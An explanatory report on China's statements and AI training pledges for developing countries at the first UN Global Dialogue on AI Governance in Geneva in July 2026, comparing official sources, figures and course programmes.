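# China's promise of fair AI governance and training for developing countries at the UN Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

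## What was the Geneva Dialogue, and what is the AI divide?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how countries should manage artificial intelligence. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. The first one took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. China used it to call for fair and inclusive governance, and offered to help developing countries build AI skills, partly through training programmes. This was an offer to help close the AI divide, which involves much more than a shortage of trained people.

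### Where the Dialogue came from

The idea dates to 2017 in the timeline accompanying UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). That year, Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that AI could upset labour markets and global security. In 2023 an advisory body he had convened called for global governance of AI. The member states took up the call in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a list of shared commitments on digital technology attached to a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future. Those commitments included setting up two new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue on governance.

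The UN General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Member states adopted it by consensus, according to the meeting's official site, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so no government, including those of the United States and China, insisted on a vote.

The Dialogue has limited time, scope and funding. It meets for at most two days a year, alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. It does not cover military AI. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to staff it "within existing resources and mandates" and relied on voluntary donations to pay for participants from developing countries to travel.

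The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed one. For Geneva these were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. A joint secretariat organised the meeting. Its four members, named in a United Nations (2026) advisory three weeks earlier, were the Secretary-General's executive office, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications) and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work, as Tammsaar and Guterres both said at the opening session (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*, machine-made transcript).

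CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, and that total attendance passed 3,000. The figures in the opening speeches were somewhat higher. Guterres spoke of 193 nations, the UN's full membership, and Tammsaar welcomed nearly 4,000 people.

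eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four themes for the programme: AI's opportunities and implications; "bridging AI divides"; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. The organisers had condensed seven topics from the resolution into these four. On a planning page from before the meeting, the United Nations placed two of the seven under "bridging AI divides": capacity gaps in developing countries, and the development of open-source software, open data and open AI models. A government offering both courses and free models could therefore present them under the same theme.

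Capacity was also the topic governments most wanted to discuss. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to the UN's opening-day release, which IT-Online reprinted. Most other groups put safety first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution background briefing, leaves open how governance bodies should rank the two aims. Because the submissions came from those who chose to write in, they are a weak guide to world opinion, but a better guide to what the delegations wanted. The timetable did not follow the delegations' wishes, giving two hours to the session on AI divides and three hours each to the sessions on safety and on human rights.

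### What the meeting can produce

The resolution required the first Dialogue to produce one document, a summary drafted by its two co-chairs. Governments do not sign the summary, and it creates no rules.

That summary has now appeared. López and Tammsaar observed four areas of "emerging convergence", as reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI holds great promise for development but also carries risks; divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, particularly the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

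The first two of the four points mention capacity-building. The chairs say AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone", and they call sustained investment, cooperation and access to technology essential for countries disadvantaged by the divides. According to CADE, the chairs also recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. None of the four points includes a sum, a donor or a deadline.

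The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could achieve more. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea will chair it. They must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance, which would then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly will hold that review during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and may decide there whether to continue the Dialogue. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that, for now, the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

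*Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, cautiously concludes that the Dialogue can matter even though it cannot bind the United States or China. Chatham House argues that it can connect the many existing governance schemes and spare smaller countries a choice between incompatible ones. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House takes to mean shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents. The resolution contains no procedure for recording the pledges of help that states made in Geneva or for checking that they keep them.

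### What the Scientific Panel counted

The Scientific Panel, the other body set up by the 2025 resolution, supplies the Dialogue with evidence. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality; China, Germany and the United States have two each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Assembly wants the Panel's work to be relevant to policy but forbids the Panel to prescribe policies.

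The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. Its members had finished it in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), an article by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. In a press release that day, the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report for 2027.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compiled figures on who makes advanced AI, two of which compare countries directly.

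| In 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The first row covers only the clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) that researchers know about, and the second counts small and giant models equally. Even so, there is little doubt that AI is concentrated in the United States and China, which have nine-tenths of the computing power and made 94 of the 107 models. The gap between the two is harder to measure, because China had a fifth of America's computing power but made more than half as many notable models.

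Further up the supply chain, a single company often has 80 per cent or more of the world market. The Dutch firm ASML has that share in machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC in making leading-edge chips, and the US firm Nvidia in designing AI chips. Private firms also produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Companies therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and access to models, whatever governments agree among themselves.

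On data, the Scientific Panel found that developers build and test AI models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although over 1,000 already have the necessary social and digital groundwork. On expertise, the Panel judged that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical knowledge to assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them.

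### From the digital divide to the AI divide

The digital divide, an older and simpler notion than the AI divide, is the gap between people who have connections and devices and people who do not. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of humanity, use the internet in 2026, up from 6.1 billion a year before, and that 2 billion remain offline. In July, officials in Geneva were still using an older figure of 2.2 billion. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reported for Xinhua from the same ITU data that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Fast 5G mobile networks reach 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income countries.

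A country could close that gap and still be behind, because the AI divide covers both access to AI and the ability to build and govern it. The Scientific Panel breaks that ability down into infrastructure, above all computing power; talent; and governance, meaning officials and institutions that can understand and regulate the technology. The Panel warned that a country relying on foreign models, cloud services and data can use AI every day and still have little say over the rules the AI follows, the protections built into it or how well it suits local conditions.

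The Panel cites figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, showing that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Taking part in the Geneva Dialogue partly addresses their absence from these discussions, but doesn't directly help them develop a strategy.

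Investment is similarly unequal. According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres told delegates that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" in comparison. He gave no figure for public investment. The comparison shows how far aid is from matching private investment, but it is a poor measure of need because most countries have no use for the largest private data centres.

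AI capacity-building is the usual name for help that narrows the divide. It covers the skills, institutions, data, computing power and money a country needs to develop, use and regulate AI itself. Training courses are one part of this. The Scientific Panel describes four stages by which AI turns into economic results: the technology itself, access to it, adoption, when organisations rebuild their work around it, and uneven spread through firms and sectors. Skills matter most at the adoption stage, but so do usable data, new procedures and money for the upfront costs. Training an official therefore gives a ministry only part of what it needs to adopt AI.

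Most of the countries that seek such help belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. At the UN they negotiate mainly through the Group of 77 and China. The group began with 77 members in 1964 and now has more than 130. China aligns itself with the group and puts forward joint positions with it. Beijing also counts China as part of the Global South, but by the Panel's figures it is an unusual member. The AI divide differs from the older divide between rich and poor countries. China is with the United States on the side that builds AI, while Germany and Japan are among the countries, along with Chad and Bolivia, that share the last tenth of the computing power.

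Open-weight models could give developing countries some control over the AI they use. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Chinese officials usually call such models open source, but the Scientific Panel uses that term only for models whose makers also release some of what is needed to rebuild them, such as the training data.

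Open-weight models appeal to governments without an AI industry because they offer independence. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But the developer also cannot monitor or stop misuse, and anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Although the models are free to download, the most capable ones need a lot of hardware, and a ministry that has to rent it abroad loses some of that independence.

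## What did China say and promise in Geneva, and was it new?

China's offers in Geneva included open models. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke in the plenary on 6 July. His speech, which is under 400 words in the English version, made three proposals: AI for all, open-source cooperation, and jointly building global governance. He gave no figures or deadlines for any of them and did not mention training. Two Chinese diplomats, Jia Guide and Shen Jian, went into more detail at other meetings in Geneva, but the published accounts of their remarks contain no figure for future training either.

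### Li Lecheng's speech

The fullest English record of the speech is the United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced from the interpreters' English. The transcript garbles names, rendering the minister's as "Li Shengli" and Alibaba's Qwen models as "Kwang". 中国电子报's *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), a report from the trade newspaper China Electronics News, names the minister correctly and gives the same three proposals in the same order. The newspaper credits the ministry's news account and state television, so its wording is probably close to what the ministry wanted people in China to read.

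Li began "AI for all" by saying that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". He then pointed to China's 2024 plan for AI capacity-building and to "concrete projects" of South-South and triangular cooperation, but named none of the projects. South-South cooperation is the UN's term for aid between developing countries, and triangular cooperation adds a richer country or an international body as a third partner. He said future help would run through the Group of Friends, the UN coalition that China co-chairs with Zambia, and would go above all to the Global South.

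The two versions differ on what that help is for. In the English version, China would support other countries in developing "AI capabilities". In the report by 中国电子报, it would help them develop AI "technologies and services" (技术和服务). The English offer is more generous, because a country keeps its own capabilities but may depend on a foreign supplier for services. However, the difference is weak evidence of what Beijing intends, since it could come from an interpreter's choice of word or a press officer's shortening.

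Li called open-source AI "a shared asset for all humanity". He credited Qwen and the models of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, with making AI much cheaper and easier to adopt. He said China would keep promoting open-source AI in industry, universities and research institutes. This was a safe proposal, and France's minister, three speakers later, also put open-source models among her priorities. Li had the advantage that he could name Chinese models people already use. He did not say that their makers would keep releasing new ones, which is primarily the companies' decision.

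The governance proposal was the vaguest. Li said AI brings "unforeseen risk and challenges" but didn't name any. He mentioned a balance between development and safety, China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, and "technical ethics review", which is probably the interpreter's phrase for the ethics committees that vet scientific research in China. He said global rules should rest on "broad international consensus". He closed by inviting the delegates to the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which opened eleven days later.

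Chinese members of the Scientific Panel also spoke, and according to 中国电子报 they gave a systematic presentation of China's achievements in AI, its experience in governing it and its contributions abroad. Such a presentation is odd for Panel members, who serve in a personal capacity, though the scientists might describe their remarks differently.

### Jia Guide on the AI divide

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, was blunter than his minister when he spoke the same day in the session on AI divides. According to the UN transcript, *Bridging AI divides*, he told countries to "abandon the mindset of technological hegemony and barriers", asked for an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI development, and opposed "drawing ideological lines". The obvious target is the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, though Jia did not name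 it. He also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products independently, "without being coerced into taking sides".

The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), is milder. It keeps the sentence on digital sovereignty but leaves out the references to hegemony and ideological lines. It also omits most of what Jia said about China's record, including the only part that touched on training.

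On AI capacity-building, Jia described what China had already done. Jia said China's proposals had helped bring about the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, and that China had held "workshops on AI capacity building". Two months earlier, Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador in New York, had said in a speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that the Group of Friends had organised three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states. So the workshops took place, but on a small scale, and Jia did not promise more of them.

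Jia also did not discuss funding, and he took no position on the global fund for AI that Guterres has said he will propose. Bangladesh, Nepal and Botswana had all supported the fund in the same session.

On 7 July Li and Jia spoke again, at a seminar held by the Geneva "Group of Friends of Global Governance", a different coalition from the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. More than 200 people attended, including officials from the United States, Britain and France, according to Xinhua's *日内瓦“全球治理之友小组”举办AI向善普惠发展研讨会* (2026). Li presented China's progress in AI and asked for stronger international cooperation. Jia said China wanted AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

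Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, describes what looks like the same seminar, since most of the speakers match. Zambia's representative there listed six measures that would let developing countries benefit from AI:

- capacity centres
- access to data
- responsible technology transfer
- representation in governance
- practical projects tied to the UN's development goals
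- financing

This list comes from a friendly country, since Zambia is China's partner in the Group of Friends, and it is a useful check on the Chinese offer. Training courses would cover part of what a capacity centre does. Open models might count towards technology transfer. China had said it wanted wider representation, which requires little of it. The published accounts of what Li and Jia said contain nothing definite on data or financing.

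Richardson also recorded two remarks from Chinese participants that were more vivid than the official speeches. One participant said engineers should make AI as accessible as "pen and paper". Another, Jin Li, asked what an AI agent might do without human oversight and who would answer for the result. Neither Li Lecheng nor Jia had been that specific about a danger in their speeches on 6 July.

### The Global Network of Centers

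China's most concrete step in Geneva came on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened. Research institutions from several continents launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building at World Trade Organization headquarters, with Fudan University in Shanghai as a founding member.

The Network is a voluntary arrangement that the UN supports. Governments nominate centres, and the centres decide what to share. According to the United Nations transcript, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, Brazil's ambassador for technology, told the next day's session on AI divides that universities, laboratories and research centres pool resources and offer one another what they have, including courses. He presented the Network as an answer to a familiar problem, that the UN has plenty of ideas about capacity-building but has trouble carrying them out.

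Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* lists open computing infrastructure and knowledge sharing as well as training programmes. The computing would matter most to countries that have almost none, but no account of the launch specifies the amount of computing power, the budget or the number of trainees.

The number of members is unclear because two sources use the figure 19 differently. The Shanghai Municipal Government says representatives of "19 countries and organizations" signed the cooperation framework at the launch. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026), an article on Fudan's website, puts the Network at nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries. For the signing, it names institutions from only twelve countries (Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India,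 Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam), plus the African Union.

Another participant, HIIG (2026), a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, counted more than 20 countries when it announced that it had joined as the first German member, nominated by Germany's foreign ministry. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres said that over 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres at his invitation. Most likely, more than 20 governments nominated a centre, 19 countries had joined by the launch, and institutions from a smaller group signed on the day. The United States is not among the countries that Zong names.

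Fudan takes part through its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which has the Shanghai government's backing and dates only from July 2025. Jin Li, who heads both the university and the centre, signed for China. According to Zong, the centre led the core preparatory work, planning the interim secretariat, drafting the operating rules and contributing proposals for the cooperation framework, the priority projects and an "offer sheet", presumably a list of what each member can provide. Whoever drafts a new body's rules has some influence over what it does later, so this work could matter more to China than the signature.

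Others also claim credit for the Network. The Saudi newspaper Okaz traced it to cooperation between a UNESCO-sponsored AI ethics centre in Riyadh, the Saudi data and AI authority, and Kenya, with other countries joining later. Zong says Fudan developed it with partners in Senegal and India, and does not list Saudi Arabia or Kenya among the developers. Both accounts come from places with an interest in the matter, but they at least make it hard to describe the Network as a Chinese project.

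Shen Jian, Jia's deputy, spoke for the Chinese government at the launch. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) quotes him calling for "more concrete and sustainable cooperation" to meet developing countries' needs in areas such as training and the use of technology. He said China was ready to help the Network find more partners and to make it a bridge for cooperation in the Global South. Of the three officials, Shen came closest to promising something new, but he only offered support in general terms.

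The UN wants more than that. Two weeks later, Mehdi Snene, an adviser in its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, told Fudan's centre, CGAIG, that the Network must produce measurable projects and "not exist merely for the sake of networking" (*AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact*, 2026). He added that the Global South should be defined by what countries can actually do in AI, not by a fixed map. China would have difficulty qualifying as part of the Global South under that definition.

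### Where the 200 training programmes come from

The figure most often cited for China's offer is 200 training programmes on the digital economy and AI over five years. Second-hand reports say the state newspaper China Daily attributed it to Li Lecheng in Geneva. But Li did not mention it in his plenary speech, Jia did not mention it in the session on AI divides, and Xinhua did not report it from the 7 July seminar where both men spoke.

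Chinese state media said little about training that week. Xinhua's 12 July round-up, *综述丨中国智慧促进人工智能向善普惠发展* (王, 马 and 陈, 2026), praised China's contribution to the Geneva meetings at length but did not mention training programmes. It covered household robots, a video-generating model, a planned constellation of a thousand computing satellites and a weather-warning system, and quoted foreign experts on the value of Chinese open-source models.

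Li may have given the number in a written statement or a private meeting, or a reporter may have added it as background. The surname could have caused some of the confusion, because three of the officials involved are called Li. In any case, China had already made the promise a year earlier.

Premier Li Qiang made the training promise in Rio de Janeiro at a summit of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The summit took place on 6 and 7 July 2025, exactly a year before the Dialogue. Li said that China would launch an initiative called Digital South and offer countries of the Global South 200 training programmes over the next five years, according to the news site Emirates7, which drew on Xinhua's account. Digital South is part of the Global Development Initiative, the framework under which China groups much of its development cooperation.

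China's aid agency repeated the promise on 30 December 2025. Zhou (2025), in *China pioneers Digital South project in interests of tech equality*, reported a briefing by the agency's spokesman, Li Ming. He said that under Digital South, China would also agree priorities with partner countries, strengthen their digital infrastructure and apply digital technology to developing medicines, farming, education and disaster warnings. Chinese and international partners could help design the projects. He gave a number only for the training.

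The programmes cover "the digital economy and artificial intelligence", so a course on online trade could count towards the 200, and neither Li Qiang nor Li Ming said how many would be about AI. The deadline is also unclear. Five years from the Rio summit would end in July 2030, but Li Ming again said "over the next five years" in December 2025, which would run to the end of 2030. A newspaper that used the same words in July 2026 would appear to give China until the middle of 2031. The Rio summit is the natural choice of starting date, since the premier made the promise there.

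China had made a smaller promise before. Its capacity-building plan of September 2024 included ten AI training and seminar projects for developing countries by the end of 2025, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A year later, three months before the deadline, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in a statement that the country had organised "multiple" AI training programmes, but did not give a number.

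### Which parts were new

Most of Li Lecheng's speech restated earlier Chinese positions. In May 2025 Fu Cong told UN members that China would protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*, 2025). At WAIC in July 2025 Li Qiang offered to work with other countries on open-source software and hardware (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The same conference adopted the Global AI Governance Action Plan that Li Lecheng cited a year later.

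| What China put forward | Who, in Geneva | Earlier version | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal right of all countries to develop AI | Li Lecheng | Fu Cong, May 2025 | Principle |
| Free choice of AI products | Jia Guide | — | Principle |
| Cooperation on open-source AI | Li Lecheng | Li Qiang, July 2025 | Restated promise |
| Help through the Group of Friends | Li Lecheng | Three workshops by May 2026 | Restated promise |
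| 200 training programmes in five years | Absent from the speeches on 6 July | Li Qiang, July 2025; aid agency, December 2025 | Restated promise |
| Fudan's membership of the Network, and support for its growth | Shen Jian and Jin Li | Nearly two years of preparation | New commitment |

Jia's definition of digital sovereignty is a position, not an offer of help, so how old it is matters less. The dash beside this principle does not mean that he invented it.

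Li Qiang spoke in Rio to BRICS members and their guests, while the Dialogue brought together delegations from most of the world. Repeating the figure of 200 there would have made it harder for China to drop. Li Lecheng instead promised active support, which is too vague to measure. This suggests that he came mainly to set out China's position on governance and offered help to developing countries as evidence of good faith.

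The Network is the only entry in the last row because it did not formally exist before 5 July. Even so, the commitment is modest. A Chinese university has agreed to cooperate with its counterparts, and a diplomat has said Beijing will support them. China could meet both commitments by continuing what Fudan already does. Over the past year, Fudan's centre has taught officials and researchers from the Global South about AI ethics, security and international cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government.

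In September 2025, in the statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between the Dialogue and WAICO, the intergovernmental AI organisation it wants to set up. But on 6 July, neither Li nor Jia mentioned WAICO in the plenary or in the session on AI divides. They may have run short of time, or they may have seen little to gain from promoting another organisation at a UN meeting just after calling the UN the main channel for governing AI.

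Both men invited everyone to Shanghai, where Xi Jinping announced a new figure at the opening of WAIC on 17 July. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over the next five years, as reported in Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026).

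## How large is the training promise, and what happens on a course?

China's promise of 5,000 training places in five years is small by its own standards. Its aid agency planned to train ten times as many people in 2025 alone, across all subjects. A typical course brings about 25 officials to China for two or three weeks of lectures and company visits, and AI may be only one of the topics.

### Are the 200 programmes and the 5,000 places one promise?

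Premier Li Qiang gave a number of courses in 2025, while Xi gave a number of places for people in 2026. The English *Full text* of Xi's speech (2026) refers to "5,000 opportunities in AI training and seminar programs", which is vaguer than the Foreign Ministry's Chinese term, 名额, meaning places for people. The subjects also differ, because Xi's places are only for AI.

Even so, Li's 200 courses would provide Xi's 5,000 places if each course had 25. Two Chinese courses are that size, according to files that Chile's agency for international cooperation has put online. One file, *发展中国家ICT技术推动下的数字经济转型研修班项目简介表*, is from the Wuhan Research Institute of Posts and Telecommunications and covers a course on the digital economy. The other, *Seminar on Regional Economic Planning, Development, and Practice* (2026), is from CIFAL Shanghai, a training centre linked to the UN. Xi may therefore have repeated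 Li's promise but counted places instead of courses, which gives a bigger number.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because 25 is close to the normal size of a Chinese aid course. Three sets of figures from officials and two from course organisers show this. *Training helps to empower Global South* (Zhou, 2025) reports two of the official sets, a plan for 2025 and a total for the past 70 years, both from Li Ming, the aid agency's spokesman. *Shared future envisioned in outline* (Zhou, 2026) gives the third, Foreign Minister Wang Yi's total for the five years since China launched its Global Development Initiative.

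| | Courses | People | People per course |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese aid training, plan for 2025 | over 2,000 | more than 50,000 | about 25 |
| All Chinese aid training, past 70 years | nearly 15,000 | more than 500,000 | about 33 |
| Capacity-building under Wang Yi's count, past five years | more than 10,000 | more than 200,000 | about 20 |
| CIFAL Shanghai, to date | 131 | 3,578 | 27 |
| Wuhan institute, since 1994 | more than 300 | about 10,000 | about 33 |

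At 20 to 33 people per course, 200 courses would train between 4,000 and 6,700 people. An official could easily have chosen 5,000 as a round number for a programme of that size without looking at Li's promise.

Chinese accounts also treat the 5,000 places and the 200 programmes separately. A Xinhua commentary of July 2026 presents the 5,000 places as one of three new measures, and separately mentions Digital South, which includes the 200 programmes, as part of China's continuing work. When the Foreign Ministry opened a workshop in Beijing in September, spokeswoman Mao Ning linked it to the 5,000 places and did not mention the 200 programmes, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026).

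No published account says whether the two promises are the same. China has promised to train roughly 10,000 people by the middle of 2031 if they are separate, or 5,000 if they are the same. Partial overlap seems most likely, since an AI course in 2027 would fit both descriptions and the wording allows officials to count it twice.

### How far 5,000 places go

The places average 1,000 a year. The Group of 77 and China has more than 130 members, so an equal split would give each developing country about 38 places over the five years, or seven or eight a year. China is unlikely to divide them equally, because Nigeria would then get the same number as Barbados, which has a far smaller population. Training eight officials a year could make a visible difference to a small government with only a few people working on digital policy, but the effect would be hard to notice in a large one.

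The AI places are also a small part of the training China already provides. A thousand people a year is 2 per cent of the 50,000 China planned to train in 2025. The 200 programmes average 40 a year, also 2 per cent of the 2,000 courses planned for 2025.

These percentages are rough because the official totals are hard to reconcile. Li Ming also told Zhou that China would offer the Global South 100,000 training and study places over five years. That is 20,000 a year, less than half the number planned for 2025. He may have been counting a narrower category, or the programme may be about to shrink. Xi's 5,000 places would be 5 per cent of the 100,000.

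The Wuhan institute runs about 50 aid courses a year, by its own account, in languages from French to Burmese. At 25 people each, that makes 1,250 places a year, more than Xi's promise requires of the whole country. The teachers, hotels and visa procedures already exist, so China can probably keep the promise if it wants to.

The promise may change little, because China could fill many of the 5,000 places by adding AI to courses it would have held anyway or by relabelling existing AI courses. Xi did not say that the places would be in addition to the training already planned.

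The amount of teaching per place can also vary widely. The workshop that Mao Ning counted towards the 5,000 lasted six days, while the Wuhan course was due to last 21. China could keep its promise with 30,000 person-days of training if every place were on a six-day workshop, or with 105,000 if every place were on a 21-day course.

### Three weeks in Wuhan

The course closest to AI in the Chilean files is the "Seminar on ICT-Driven Digital Economy Transformation for Developing Countries" (ICT is information and communications technology). The Wuhan institute scheduled it for 12 August to 1 September 2026, in English. The institute belongs to the same state-owned group as the telecoms equipment maker FiberHome. The course's file does not mention Digital South, so the course may not be one of the 200, although the subject fits.

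The trainees are government officials. Those at or below the rank of director must be under 45, and directors-general must be under 50. Applicants need a health certificate from a public hospital, and the rules exclude anyone who is pregnant or has a serious disability. Trainees may not bring family or friends. The CIFAL Shanghai file lists almost identical conditions, which suggests they are standard for this type of course.

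The Chinese version of the Wuhan programme has 15 topics. The first two are China's national conditions and "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", the official doctrine of the Communist Party. The next 12 are the world's digital economy, Chinese policy, 5G, AI, blockchain, big data, cloud computing, connected devices, optical networks, smart cities, digital marketing and the governance of cyberspace. The last topic is case studies from fields such as education, transport and finance.

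AI is one of 15 topics. The English version has 16, because it replaces the overview of the digital economy with one of the 5G industry and adds an introduction to 5G technology, but AI is still only one of them. The file does not give the hours for each topic, but a three-week course that covers so many, with travel to two other cities, can hardly treat any of them in depth. An official might come home knowing what machine learning is for, but probably few could judge whether a particular system was safe to buy.

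Much of the programme consists of visits. In Wuhan the trainees visit the institute's parent group, FiberHome's workshops and cable factory, and a cloud company that sells "digital government" systems. In Shanghai they go to a maker of medical AI, and in Yichang to a municipal data company. Lecturers come from the institute, FiberHome, a local vocational college and an ITU working group. The trainees have one assignment, a slide presentation on their own country and its digital economy, which they discuss with each other before the course ends. The file mentions no exam and no project to carry out at home.

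The CIFAL Shanghai course on regional economics, from 18 to 31 August 2026, follows a similar pattern, with an introduction to China, a lecture on the new five-year plan, another on Xi's statements about the Pudong district, visits to companies and industrial zones, and an afternoon or so of crafts and tea culture. In the English version, trainees are to base their proposals for regional development partly on the security threats their countries face as they digitalise. The Chinese version has no such instruction, and the sentence was probably left over from the file for a cybersecurity course. Working from templates lets organisers add courses quickly, which helps them reach a target like 200, but makes each course less likely to fit the countries attending.

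Neither file lists who pays for what. China appears to buy the flights, because a trainee who needs to change a ticket must go through the economic and commercial office of the Chinese embassy. CIFAL Shanghai adds that anyone who changes a ticket without permission bears the cost. China probably pays for hotels and meals too, since neither organiser tells trainees to budget for them. Trainees bring their own laptops.

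### Two weeks on AI in Shanghai

A course that China's science ministry held in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026 focused much more on AI. It had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Rwanda, according to the Fudan University centre that helped with it (CGAIG, 2026). The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet domain names, organised the course with guidance from the industry ministry.

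Eighteen lecturers from 17 universities, research institutes and companies took part, and CGAIG names 17 of the 18. Eight spoke about applications, including steel production, seismic exploration, healthcare robots and AI for smartphones. Five covered strategy and theory, including the associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism, who linked recent advances in AI to China's model of governance. One lecturer covered technical standards.

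Two lecturers dealt specifically with safety and governance. A Peking University professor spoke on public administration, and a company's international business director spoke on managing information. Yao Xu of the Fudan centre also lectured on how China balances development and security. Judging by the lecture titles, none of the three taught officials how to test a model for dangerous behaviour or draft an AI law. The titles may be misleading, but governments without technical staff badly need that knowledge, and a course with 18 lecturers had room for it.

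Five of the 17 named lecturers worked for companies: ByteDance, OPPO, MiniMax, FiberHome and Midu. The trainees also visited Ant Group, a financial technology company, and ZKH, which sells industrial supplies. The lectures and visits gave them access to people who build and sell AI, though the companies were also meeting possible customers.

The April course shows how hard it is to tell which training counts towards which promise. It took place after Li Qiang promised 200 programmes but three months before Xi promised 5,000 places. CGAIG describes it as part of a science ministry scheme for technical training and does not connect it with Digital South. The Foreign Ministry holds its own AI workshops, and the aid agency announced the 200 programmes. At least three parts of the Chinese government are therefore involved in AI training, and they may keep separate counts.

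Some courses are more technical. China Economic Net's *Can China-Africa AI cooperation turn access into local capability?* (2026) describes an AI computing programme whose curriculum one participant, an Ethiopian academic, was able to teach at home soon afterwards.

### What China has delivered

The best-documented training is a series of short workshops for diplomats and officials. China held three before Xi's promise and one after it.

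| Event | Dates | Length | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop in Shanghai, held with the UN | 3–6 September 2024 | 4 days | nearly 40 countries |
| Workshop at Tsinghua University, Beijing | 12–17 May 2025 | 6 days | 37 people from 35 countries |
| Workshop at East China Normal University, Shanghai | from 20 October 2025 | 6 days | officials from over 20 countries |
| Science ministry course, Shanghai | 11–25 April 2026 | 15 days | 21 people from 12 countries |
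| Workshop at Peking University, Beijing | 7–12 September 2026 | 6 days | representatives of 37 countries |

Shanghai Municipal Government's *China and UN collaborate on AI capacity building at Shanghai workshop* (2024) gives the dates of the 2024 workshop. China Daily gives the number of people at Tsinghua, and Zhao's *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (2025) gives the opening date there. The attendance figure for the autumn 2025 workshop is from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the figure for Peking University is from Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026).

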